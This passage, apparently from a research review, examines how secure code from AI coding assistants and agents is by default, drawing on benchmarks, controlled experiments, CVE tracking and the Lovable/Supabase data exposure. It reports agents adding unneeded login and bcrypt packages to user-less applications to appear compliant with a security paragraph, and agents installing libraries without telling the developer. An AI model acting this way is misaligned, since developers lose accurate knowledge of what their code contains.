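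Something other than AI must account for most of the improvement since the 2019 study, although Yardim and colleagues also credit AI for it. Freelancers in the 2019 study averaged about 0.4 without a security instruction and 1.8 with one, while the 2024 freelancers who did not use AI averaged 1.4 and 3.7. Perhaps the rise came from the different hiring platform, better examples on the web, or five more years of news about stolen passwords.

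The researchers didn't record the freelancers' prompts, so it's unclear whether the assistants wrote plaintext storage or suggested hashing that the freelancers left out. The freelancers also used assistants from early 2024. The newer models Rashidi tested chose a strong hash in every program, but those requests were about storing passwords, and asking for a registration page is a harder test of a default.

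### How students lost the bcrypt suggestion

Yardim and colleagues' other study is small but has screen recordings. Between August and November 2023, 21 computer science students worked on the JSF task in a laboratory, with the same four kinds of instruction. Only eight got the registration page to work, and seven submitted code with some form of hashing.

One student used everything in a ChatGPT answer except its recommendation to use bcrypt. The student was in the group that had to use AI but had no security instruction. They had asked about checking passwords, and ChatGPT mentioned bcrypt among several changes to make the page work. In the interview, the student claimed not to have been aware of security, and also said they would have stored the password securely in a company.

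The other suggestions solved the problem the student had asked about, whereas leaving out bcrypt caused no problem the student could see. If ChatGPT had put the hashing into the registration code, the student would have had to remove it deliberately to end up without it.

A second student was in the group that had to use AI and store passwords securely, and got much further. Asked about hashing, ChatGPT recommended bcrypt with a salt and supplied good code. The central line of such code is short:

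```java
String stored = BCrypt.hashpw(password, BCrypt.gensalt());
```

Java doesn't include bcrypt, so the project needs an extra library before this line will compile. The student tried to add one and failed. The next prompt began "I cannot add libraries" and asked how to hash a password. ChatGPT answered with SHA-256, roughly like this:

```java
MessageDigest md = MessageDigest.getInstance("SHA-256");
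byte[] stored = md.digest(password.getBytes());
```

This code compiles on any Java installation, and the student submitted it. It no longer had a salt or repeated rounds, and it scored 2. A third student also turned down bcrypt to avoid an external library, but asked for a random salt and got one. That program scored 5, though it still used a single fast round. This student was one of only two in the study who checked each piece of AI code before using it.

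Both students wanted code that would run without an installation, not weaker security. Java's built-in PBKDF2 would have met that need securely, and ChatGPT gave it to another student in the same group, whose program scored 5.5 and would have scored 6 if the student had not altered the code. An assistant with a more robust default would have suggested PBKDF2 in reply to "I cannot add libraries." The override came partly from the student's impatience and partly from ChatGPT's second answer, which was itself an insecure default.

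Installation trouble probably affects beginners most. Of the 80 freelancers, 43 used bcrypt, most of them through an external library. The paper reports that five students received a bcrypt suggestion from ChatGPT, and only one of them submitted it. That student had never heard of salting and had pasted the code, which happened to work.

The same study contains the only perfect score in the series. A student with no security instruction searched for hashing and salting unprompted and read OWASP's advice to use Argon2. The advice came without code, so the student asked Microsoft Copilot for "java argon2id" and followed the links in its answer to learn how to install the library. Copilot helped the student past the obstacle that had stopped the others, but only after the student had decided to use Argon2.

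A coding agent that installs packages itself would discover that the library was missing before the developer did. It could then add the library, switch to PBKDF2 or fall back on SHA-256, and a developer who looked only at the finished registration page could not tell which it had done.

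## Coding agents with and without security requirements in the prompt

The password studies mostly couldn't separate an assistant's insecure choices from the developer's. Other studies avoid this problem by leaving the developer out. Researchers send a model or an agent an ordinary request, check the code it returns, then repeat the request with a security instruction added. The code from the plain request reflects the tool's defaults. Any improvement with the instruction is security that the tool can provide but doesn't by default, and developers seldom ask for it.

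### What models write when nobody mentions security

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) covers 11 recent models and continues a series that began a year earlier. Veracode sells security testing, so it gains when companies worry about AI-written code, but it explains its test in detail.

Each of the 80 tasks is a single function in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python with part of the code removed. The model fills in the missing part from a comment describing what it should do. The task includes no mention of security, and it always has at least one secure and one insecure solution. There are five tasks for each pairing of a language with one of four flaws. Veracode then uses its own scanner to look for the flaw in the finished function, and nobody checks the results by hand.

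Three of the flaws are SQL injection, cross-site scripting (XSS) and weak cryptography. The fourth, log injection, arises when a program copies a visitor's text into its log file:

```python
logging.info("Login failed for " + username)
```

An attacker can submit a username that contains a line break followed by a fake log entry, which someone reading the log later could mistake for a real one.

In July the models chose the secure version in 56% of tasks, compared with 55% in the first report. Nearly all the code compiled. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 at 62% each, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. Six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%.

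In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began, with an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%, which Veracode called a record, up from a previous high of 68%. But a year earlier, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. One percentage point is less than one task on an 80-task test, so the best model of October 2026 was about as secure by default as the best model of October 2025. The average did rise, but the October 2026 average covers 18 models instead of 11. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that part of the rise may come from which models were on the list.

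The results differ enormously by flaw:

| Flaw | Secure in July 2026 | Secure in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| XSS | 15.4% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12.4% | 12.6% |

Vonk couldn't reconcile these rows with the headline figure, because the four October figures average only about 50%. The July report probably explains the mismatch. In it, general-purpose models averaged 52% and coding-specialised models 51%, so the overall average could not have been 56% if those two groups made up the 11 models. The breakdowns must cover a larger set, most likely the 100 or more models Veracode has tested since the series began.

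If so, the table mostly reflects old models and obscures much of how the new ones perform. A rough calculation, assuming 18 new models joined a pool of 100 to 150, puts the new models at about 33% to 40% on XSS, a little over 90% on SQL injection and cryptography, and still only about 14% on log injection. These figures would account for most of the announced 62%.

The improvement on XSS contradicts Veracode's prediction in July that there would be none. Veracode argued that a model can learn safe database queries as a pattern because they are safe whatever data flows through them, whereas avoiding XSS and log injection requires tracing where a piece of text came from. Vonk suggests that XSS improved anyway because the fix is almost always the same, such as writing `textContent` instead of `innerHTML`, so a model can make the safe choice without knowing the text's source. Log injection has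 no equally standard fix.

The model also can't trace where a variable's data came from in this test, because it is given only one function. Leaving a variable unescaped may be correct if another part of the program has already cleaned it. The 12% on log injection therefore measures how often models clean text as a precaution. It doesn't mean that attackers could exploit the other 88% of log lines.

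### Working servers that attackers could break into

BaxBench (Vero and others, 2025) avoids some of these problems by having models write a whole backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server, and then trying to exploit it. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) summarises the results. Across 392 tasks and 11 models, about half of the working backends were exploitable. Adding a general security reminder to the prompt helped reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, but not the others.

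The researchers confirmed these vulnerabilities by carrying out the attacks. However, each model answered one request in a single attempt, mostly as a single file in a framework the researchers had chosen. It could not run the program and revise it, as an agent does. The scores are also from 2025.

Newer models write working code far more often, but most of it still has the flaw the task was designed to expose. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a July test by Ilya Kabanov of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw, so at best about four in ten working answers were secure. Checkmarx, which sells application security, paid for the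 study and said it had no influence on the design or the conclusions.

### One hundred specifications, each built four times

Andročec wrote 100 specifications for web applications, from single-purpose tools to platforms with several kinds of user, and froze them before generating any code. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5, each built two complete applications from every specification, 400 in total.

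The two requests differed by one paragraph. The simplest specification is for a page with a box for a visitor's name and a greeting. The plain request adds only that the application must run and come with a short guide. The other version also includes a paragraph of "mandatory" security requirements based on OWASP's list of common web risks. These include parameterised database queries, bcrypt or Argon2 for passwords, protection against forged requests, secure cookies and security headers (settings that tell the browser to restrict what a page can do). Users may act only on their own records, and secrets must stay out of the code.

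Nobody repaired the 400 generated applications. Of these, 386 built and started properly, and Andročec kept the other 14 as they were. A fixed set of scanners then examined the source code, checked the declared dependencies (outside packages an application lists as required) against databases of known flaws, and probed the running applications.

| | Plain request | With the security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
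| Findings in all 200 applications | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex CLI | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity findings about dependencies | 198 | 344 |
| Declared dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Declared dependencies per application, Codex CLI | 3.0 | 6.5 |

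After adjustment for tool, language and complexity, applications built with the paragraph had about 65% as many findings as those built without it (rate ratio 0.65, 95% interval 0.60 to 0.71). The effect was nearly the same for both agents. The paragraph added less than three minutes to each agent's median building time, which rose from 180 to 350 seconds for Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds for Codex.

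So both agents could have written safer applications from the start, and the improvement is a rough guide to what better defaults might achieve in a new application.

### What the scanners could and could not see

All 6,721 findings are unconfirmed scanner reports. Andročec excluded 832 others as probable false alarms but didn't test whether an attacker could exploit any of the rest. Nearly half of the 6,721 were labeled "low", and another 961 were informational.

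More than half of the findings came from a passive scan, which examines an application's responses without attacking it. This kind of scan detects missing headers, weakly protected cookies and error pages that reveal too much, and the security paragraph in the prompt requires protections against exactly these problems. Part of the drop in findings therefore shows only that agents follow a specific instruction when a scanner can check the result.

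Serious findings in the application's own code fell by half, which is better evidence because these findings involve dangerous code rather than missing settings. However, the result is based on only 49 findings across 200 applications.

The scanners probably also missed some of the benefit, because they can detect a missing cookie flag but usually not a missing check on who may open an album. If the paragraph made agents add such checks more often, these counts would barely change.

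The paragraph helped less in larger applications. It cut findings by 37% and 41% in the two simpler groups, and by 30% and 26% in the two more complex ones. The intervals overlap, so the pattern could be due to chance. A plausible reason for it is that an application needs only one set of headers and cookie settings, however much the rest of its code grows.

### Login code that nobody ordered

Dependencies doubled because the agents added login or session packages to applications that had no users. Of the 46 specifications for Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript on servers, 20 described applications with no users, accounts or sessions. Andročec could compare 38 pairs of applications built from those 20 specifications. With the security paragraph, 36 of the 38 declared a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 without it.

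The wording of the security paragraph explains much of this. It tells agents to hash passwords, secure session cookies and restrict users to their own resources. It calls these steps mandatory and doesn't limit them to applications that have those features. An agent asked for a greeting page can either decide that the requirements don't apply or add features that they apply to. Many added features, since doing so visibly satisfies the requirements and leaving the features out looks like ignoring the instructions.

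Some of the 36 may have needed a session package without having a login, because protection against forged requests often keeps its token in a session. That can't explain why the agents added bcrypt, a password-hashing library, to applications without users. They added it in 58 of the Node.js pairs, and at most 49 of those applications had any users, so at least nine got the library without having users.

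In the accounting set out at the start, the security paragraph in the prompt lowers d, the share of choices with an insecure default, but raises N, the number of choices. A greeting page with a login, for example, also has to handle password resets, session lifetimes and stored accounts correctly. Andročec suggests fitting the requirements to the application. Conditional wording would be an easy way to do this, but the experiment didn't test it, or a prompt that forbade new packages.

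The longer list of packages also explains why high-severity findings rose overall, from 301 to 398, even as the agents' own code improved. Among Node.js applications, the number of declared packages grew 2.2-fold and high-severity warnings about packages grew 1.8-fold, so the warnings per package did not increase. An earlier trial on 12 programs found no high-severity problems when the prompt included the paragraph, but the larger sample did not reproduce that result.

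### Choosing bcrypt or bcryptjs

The paragraph asked for strong password hashing and let the agent choose the package. All the high-severity warnings that appeared only because of a newly added package came from installing bcrypt, the database driver sqlite3, or connect-sqlite3, which stores sessions. The known flaws were in the other packages that these three bring in to download, unpack and compile code.

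The 12 applications that used only equivalents without the chain, such as bcryptjs in place of bcrypt, had no high-severity warnings, while the 67 that used at least one package with the chain averaged 5.1 each. Andročec noticed the difference after seeing the data, and Claude Code had built 11 of the 12, so the finding is tentative and needs to be tested in another experiment. The warnings may also overstate the danger, because much of the chain is used during installation, where an attacker who sends requests to the finished site can't easily reach it.

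An agent's choice of packages is also a security default, and a developer who reads only the application's code won't see it. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, describe how an agent asked for a login may install a hashing library without mentioning it in its reply. They also collect signs that models strongly favor certain packages. In one study, eight models used popular libraries such as NumPy unnecessarily in about 45% of cases. In Amplifying's survey of Claude Code, the agent switched completely from one database library, Prisma, to another, Drizzle, when the underlying model changed.

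Agents add new dependencies much less often when they work on existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 changes that five agents had proposed to established projects on GitHub. Agents imported a library in 29.5% of the changes but added a new dependency in only 1.3%, and most of the commonly added packages were for testing and other development work. The 1.3% figure may be somewhat low, because the researchers relied on text matching, which can miss unusual cases, and found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript changes. Even so, the growth in packages that Andročec saw looks like a problem of new applications, where the agent writes the whole dependency list.

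### Adding a feature to an existing project

A security instruction has achieved much less when agents change existing software, which is what most professional work involves. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a test built from 186 real feature requests in open-source Python projects averaging 236,000 lines. A human developer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, had an agent write it again from a description of what it should do, and ran separate tests for whether the feature worked and whether the old vulnerability had returned.

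Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often when run in SWE-agent, an agent framework that supplies the instructions and tools a model uses to edit files and run programs. This combination produced working features for 57% of the requests, but only 11.8% were also secure. None of the 12 combinations of model and framework got above 12.9% on security.

The prompts for these runs already contained a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger hints with the same model and framework. In one, the agent picked the likely types of weakness from a list before writing the code with those in mind. In the other, the researchers told the agent which type of weakness the task was about. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

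| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 of 186 | 22 | 21% |
| Agent picks the likely weaknesses first | 93 of 186 | 27 | 29% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 103 of 186 | 28 | 27% |

The hints made working code somewhat more likely to be secure, but they also broke features. Picking the weaknesses first produced five more secure solutions but 13 fewer working ones. Differences of five or six tasks in a single run could easily be chance. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the general reminder, because every published run included it.

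The agent was poor at predicting which weakness a task might introduce. It picked seven types per task on average, when the right answer was usually one, and still often missed it. Even the right type doesn't show the agent how to avoid the weakness. For example, one task was to write the Django function that checks a password. Django does the slow hashing even when there is no usable password to compare, so that every failed login takes about as long. Claude's version worked but returned immediately in those cases, so an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist. To avoid the flaw, the agent had to understand why Django does the seemingly unnecessary hashing.

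Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that a human had got wrong, so the original developers would score zero, and an agent that avoids the flaw in a fifth of its working solutions has done better than they did. We can infer little from these scores about how often agents introduce vulnerabilities in ordinary feature requests. The results do show that models can get better at writing working code without getting equally better at writing secure code. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the tasks that all the models solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure more often (30.4% versus 21.4%, averaged over the three frameworks).

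Andročec interprets the contrast with the 400 new applications as a matter of defaults. In a new application, the agent receives the security instruction while it is still choosing the settings. In an old project, the headers, cookies and password library were chosen long ago, and the remaining risk lies in the logic of the feature.

### Why studies of prompting disagree

Other experiments had mixed results. According to Andročec's review, Deng and others ran 360 controlled trials that varied the agent, the model and the user's prompt, and scored whether a known vulnerability came back when an agent reproduced a task. They found that light changes to the prompt were the most effective remedy. Tony and others found that security-focused prompts substantially reduced weaknesses in Python code from GPT models. Kharma and others tested five models in four languages and found that prompting changed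 which types of weakness appeared, but produced no statistically significant reduction in the total number of vulnerabilities.

A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that prompting has no effect, but it is a reason not to rely on prompting. The change in vulnerability types also matters because a model told to write secure code may add a check against one flaw but introduce another while rewriting the code. A study that counts only the targeted flaw would record this as a success.

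Differences in models and instructions probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. BaxBench's reminder helped only the reasoning models, and the plain instruction that Lu and colleagues added to cryptography tasks helped GPT-5.5 far more than the older Llama. A reminder can help only if the model already knows the secure way to do something. Reasoning isn't strictly necessary, since GPT-5.5 improved with it switched off. Andročec's paragraph lists specific measures, which leaves less for the model to work out than "be secure" does.

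In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) had twelve developers build parts of a Java system for managing user accounts with GPT-5.2. They then trained the developers to think through where a protection belongs and to state security assumptions in their prompts, and had them build a comparable set of features.

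Two reviewers read all 24 submissions by hand and confirmed 162 weaknesses before the training and 111 after it. Critical weaknesses fell from 24 to 5. The order was the same for everyone and there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with the task and the tool.

The largest fall, 53%, was in authorisation flaws, which concern who may see or change what. Weaknesses in sessions and browser protections hardly changed. This is nearly the reverse of Andročec's scanner results, but the two are compatible. A fixed paragraph can require secure cookies in any application, but only someone who knows the application can specify that a manager may read a report and a colleague may not. Training of this sort may therefore address flaws that secure defaults don't, though it depends on every developer remembering to apply it.

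### Security that nobody has to request

The vendor's standing instructions, a rules file in the project, or the model's training could make an agent behave as if someone had asked for security. There is less evidence for these than for prompts.

Vendors put standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, before every request. Veracode tests models without these instructions, so its scores may understate the security of finished products. In Andročec's experiment, Claude Code and Codex CLI ran with their vendors' instructions and still averaged about 20 findings per application without the security paragraph. SusVibes used each framework's recommended system prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that, on tasks all three frameworks solved, 23.3% of SWE-agent's solutions were secure, compared with 20.1% for OpenHands and 17.4% for Claude Code. The frameworks also differ in tools and workflow,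 so these differences can't be attributed to the instructions.

These experiments show how much security work agents leave undone despite their built-in instructions, but not how much those instructions help, because neither team changed the vendor's text while holding the rest constant. A vendor could easily test this by moving a paragraph like Andročec's into the system prompt. The paragraph would have to specify when its requirements apply, or agents might add logins even to simple greeting pages.

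Project rule files, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, hold instructions that an agent reads before each task. One developer can write the file and everyone on the project benefits, including those who never think about security. Andročec recommends putting security requirements there, but tested them only in the prompt. At the start of a new application, the same requirements would probably work about as well in a rule file as in the prompt. They might have less effect in a long session, when the agent's context also contains thousands of lines of code and conversation.

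Such files are popular, but it is less certain that agents obey them. Lulla and Zhang report a lack of controlled studies on this question for agents that run code and install packages, and they have registered a study that would partly fill this gap. They will have Claude Code and Codex build five projects in stages, in Python and JavaScript, with no rule file, with mild preferences or with outright prohibitions, and will record which libraries the agents choose and whether they disclose them. They will also test lists of allowed and banned packages, and settings that make the agent ask before acting. Such settings should hold better than written rules, since the agent can't override them. The study has no results yet, and it will measure the choice of libraries rather than the security of the code, so the effect of a security rule file will still need to be measured separately.

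Training would build the secure choice into the model, so the prompt wouldn't have to ask for it. The controlled evidence comes from experiments that altered a model's behaviour and compared the results. He and Vechev trained a prefix, a set of numbers fed to the model ahead of the request, that made its code more secure without changing its weights. The activation method in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, described earlier, did the same for cryptographic code in 2026. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial agent don't have.

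For commercial models, the only comparisons available are between finished products. In October 2025, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 scored 72% and 70% on Veracode's test, while Veracode reported that nearly all competitors' scores had stayed flat or fallen. The average was still about 55% in spring 2026 (Veracode, *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, 2026), and by July the best OpenAI model in the test had dropped to 68%. Something in how OpenAI made its models evidently improved their defaults, and a later model lost part of the gain. Across the whole series, reasoning models averaged 56% and non-reasoning models 51%. Models specialised for code scored no higher than others.

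Veracode's conclusion that security needs deliberate training is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it because they don't separate models that had such training from models that had only seen better code. A vendor could test this by running the 80 tasks on the same model before and after training it on secure code. The same run should include tests of whether features work, because in SusVibes the hint that produced the largest share of secure code also broke the most features.

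## Vulnerabilities in AI-written code after release

Tests of coding agents end once the agent has written the code. To learn what happens after release, researchers work backwards from public sources such as CVE entries, GitHub project histories and live websites. They first have to establish whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code, which researchers in a laboratory study already know.

### Working out who wrote the code

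Most software projects keep their history in Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit with an author, a date and a message. Some AI tools mark their commits. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude` to the message, and some agents commit from a bot account.

Many AI-written commits have no signature, because developers can delete it and Copilot's inline suggestions never leave one. Human commits can also look AI-written. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that Git doesn't verify signature fields and that a tool may share its name with a person, so a contributor called Claude could look like an agent. A file such as `CLAUDE.md` is weaker evidence, because it shows that a project uses a tool but not which commits the tool wrote. Even a genuine signature covers the whole commit, including any lines the developer typed, and *Debt Behind the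 AI Boom* (2026) notes that developers often mix AI-written code with their own.

Pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject, give a clearer record of which code AI wrote. Some agents open them from their own accounts, and some platforms label them. AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by agents, relies on these accounts and labels and on commit metadata, so it leaves out most code that developers wrote with an assistant and submitted under their own names. A comparison group of "human" pull requests may therefore contain a lot of AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

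A classifier could in principle recognise unlabelled AI code from its style, but when AI code is rare, many of the commits it flags may be human-written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI tools wrote 50 of 1,000 commits, and that a classifier flags 90% of those and 5% of the human-written ones. It would flag 45 AI commits and about 48 human ones.

In 2023, Yujia Fu and colleagues searched public GitHub projects for code that developers had credited to Copilot and found security weaknesses in 35.8% of 435 snippets. Developers who credit Copilot may not be typical, and that version of Copilot has since been replaced. The result is mainly useful as early evidence that developers put Copilot code with security weaknesses into real projects.

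### The Vibe Security Radar

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) has counted published vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced since May 2025. The Vibe Security Radar works backwards from each fix:

1. It loads advisories from public vulnerability databases and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It runs `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty lines came from.
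3. It checks those commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools.
4. AI models read the fix and the suspect commit, and judge whether the commit caused the flaw or merely touched the same file.

According to Georgia Tech SSLab, an early AI screening step has a precision of about 80%, and an AI agent with access to the project's history then investigates further. The accuracy of the final list is less clear.

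The second step works best when the fix changes a faulty line. A fix for a missing permission check may only add lines, which leaves no obvious line to trace. The tracker has still found several such flaws, but it may miss them more often than other kinds.

| Period | Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools |
|---|---|
| 2025, from May | About 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
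| March 2026, incomplete | 35 |

The 2025 figure comes from Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (April 2026) and the monthly figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Together, these figures add up to 74. *VibeGuard* (2026) dates that total to 20 March, so the March figure probably covers only about three weeks. The latest figures on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* dashboard show 78 cases as of 24 March 2026, 43 of them high or critical.

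The steep increase doesn't show that AI-written code became less secure. Agents were writing more code, and people usually find flaws some time after release, so the count would have risen even if the number of flaws per line had stayed the same. People were also searching harder. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the growth in CVEs overall partly to numbering authorities clearing backlogs and to open-source projects receiving sustained scrutiny for the first time.

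A single project, OpenClaw, accounts for about 20 of the confirmed cases and five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people control through chat apps, and it has more than 300 security advisories. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told Infosecurity Magazine that the project relies heavily on AI but that its authors had removed most of the AI signatures. Zhao estimates that the true number of cases across open-source software is five to ten times what the tracker detects, or roughly 400 to 700. This estimate is extrapolated from heavily AI-written projects like OpenClaw, so it could be well off for others.

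Claude Code appears most often, but Zhao attributes much of this to the tool always signing its commits. The tracker can't rank tools by security.

The tracker also cannot show whether AI code is safer than human code. It scanned 46,831 advisories and had a fix for about 24% of them, or some 11,200. The 78 cases are 0.7% of the advisories with fixes, while Claude Code alone wrote more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in early 2026. The lower share is not good evidence that AI code is safer, because many of the advisories concern code that people wrote years earlier. With Zhao's correction for missed cases, the 0.7% would rise to between 3.5% and 7%.

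The individual entries are more informative about defaults than the totals. In one OpenClaw flaw, a developer could restrict a chat channel to a list of approved users, but if the list was empty, the program accepted messages from anyone who could send to that channel. In another flaw, a program called qui trusted requests from any website. Both have a generic safe default that an agent could choose without being asked. An empty list should admit nobody, and other websites should have no access unless the developer names them. A third flaw, also in OpenClaw, is less generic. The program identified approved users by display name, and an attacker could change their own display name to match. To avoid this flaw, the agent had to know how that chat service handles names.

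### Lovable, Supabase and the missing access rules

The tracker covers only flaws with a public fix, so it misses flaws in most websites that agents build for people who never publish the code. The best-documented failure in such sites involves Lovable, a service that builds websites from a written description.

A Lovable site typically sends requests directly from the visitor's browser to a database hosted by another company, often Supabase. Each request includes a key that Supabase intends to be public, so the key doesn't restrict access. Row-level security, a set of database rules about who may read or change each row, is supposed to protect the data.

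Suppose the agent creates this table:

```sql
create table profiles (user_id uuid, email text, phone text);
```

A logged-in customer's page requests that customer's profile. Anyone can copy the request from their browser and change it to ask for every row. If row-level security is off, the database sends them all. These lines prevent it:

```sql
alter table profiles enable row level security;

create policy "Own profile only" on profiles
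  for select to authenticated
  using ((select auth.uid()) = user_id);
```

The first statement blocks the site's visitors from accessing the table. The policy then lets each logged-in customer read their own row. A developer who runs only the first statement gets a site that shows no data, and the quickest fix is a policy with the condition `using (true)`, which lets everyone read every row again.

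In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding a vulnerability on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Changing one request returned the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the homepages of 1,645 sites in Lovable's showcase and altered their database requests in the same way. It found 303 inadequately protected endpoints (addresses that answer requests) on 170 sites, 10.3% of those checked. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services.

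Palmer worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable, but the scan is simple enough for others to check. An engineer at Palantir also found the same problem independently and demonstrated it publicly in April. The 10.3% figure is probably too low, because the script checked only homepages, not pages behind logins, and some of the 1,645 sites may have had no database. But some of the tables may have held information that the owners meant to publish.

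Both companies' defaults failed. According to Palmer's advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Supabase turns on row-level security by default for tables created in its dashboard, but not for tables created with SQL, the language of the example above. Agents that write SQL therefore got the unsafe default, because Supabase had secured only the dashboard, which agents were least likely to use.

By default, Lovable built sites that depended entirely on these rules, but it did not reliably write them. Palmer's disclosure to the company describes the rules as lax or insufficient unless the user asked for them. Lovable was better placed than Supabase to prevent the exposure, because its agent had written the page that made visitors' browsers query the database directly. Most of Lovable's customers could not have been expected to notice the exposure.

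Lovable's documented response was to release a version with a "security scan" on 24 April 2025. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether a table had any policy, so a table with `using (true)` would pass. When Palmer tested Linkable again a month later, logged-in requests seemed to obey the rules, but a request with the login information removed could still read and write everything. Palmer added a record marked "paid" without paying. The published timeline, which ends on 29 May when Palmer made the vulnerability public, lists no change by Supabase.

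Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data (US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*). That may settle who is liable under the contract, but it doesn't help customers who don't know about row-level security.

### More code for the same reviewers

Growth in the amount of code can cancel out the gain from secure defaults. Suppose reviewers catch half of the insecure choices today, and AI tools triple the amount of code. If nothing else changes, reviewers would have to catch five-sixths of the insecure choices to keep the number shipped from rising.

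The most quoted figures on the volume of AI-written code and its flaws come from companies that sell security products. One of them, Apiiro, reported in September 2025 that developers using AI in large companies made three to four times as many commits as their colleagues, and that monthly security findings in AI-written code had risen tenfold in six months. These were scanner findings, and AI use also grew over those six months, so the tenfold rise doesn't measure the change in flaws per line.

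CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code, according to *VibeGuard*. Its count covers all issues, not only vulnerabilities. The unit of measurement also affects such comparisons. In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, Codex looked safer per line than per function.

### What reviewers do with agents' pull requests

There is better evidence on how maintainers respond to agents' work. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, which five agents had opened on popular GitHub projects between late 2024 and autumn 2025. They searched titles and descriptions for security terms, then read all 2,598 matches. About half were false alarms. The remaining 1,293 pull requests, 3.85% of the full set, were mainly about security, and most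 of them added a security feature, such as a login, or fixed a flaw.

Maintainers merged 61.5% of the agent-written security pull requests they decided on, compared with 77.3% of other agent-written pull requests. The median time to a decision was 3.9 hours for security work and 7 minutes for the rest. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially cautious when agents change security code. For pull requests that people wrote in the same projects, the gap in merge rates was only 4.3 points (79.2% for security work and 83.5% for the rest).

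The breakdown by agent suggests a different explanation:

| Agent | Security work merged | Other work merged | Median time, security | Median time, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.3 hours | 12.9 hours |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.1 hours | 0.9 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

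OpenAI Codex opened 65% of all pull requests but only about 22% of the security ones, and maintainers merged nearly everything it proposed. The "other" group is therefore mostly Codex's work, while the security group is mostly from Copilot and Devin, whose pull requests are merged less often on any subject. Averaging the gaps within each agent, weighted by its number of security pull requests, shrinks the difference from 15.8 points to about 4. That is almost the same as the gap for human authors, so there is little evidence that maintainers are especially cautious about agents' security work.

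The size of a pull request also matters. Maintainers merged security pull requests with short and medium-length descriptions as often as others of similar length. Among those with the longest descriptions, they merged 53.4% of security pull requests and 60.2% of others. Agents' security pull requests changed 5,301 lines on average, compared with 1,556 for the rest. A maintainer may reject a change that large because nobody has time to read it, whether or not it contains a flaw.

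More worryingly, the median time for Codex's ordinary pull requests is one minute, which is too short to review a code change properly. The developer who requested the change may have read it before the pull request existed, or may not have read it at all. A single project supplied more than a quarter of the dataset, so the one-minute figure may also reflect a few people's habits. Still, it shows that formal approval is weak evidence that anyone checked the code.

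None of this gives the catch rate, since a maintainer can reject secure code because it duplicates other work, or merge insecure code after a long discussion. To measure the catch rate, researchers need to know which proposals contained a flaw. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) gets closer by running Semgrep, a widely used scanner, on 675 pull requests by AI agents that were meant to improve security. The scanner reported at least one new problem in 104 of them (15.4%), and 853 problems in all.

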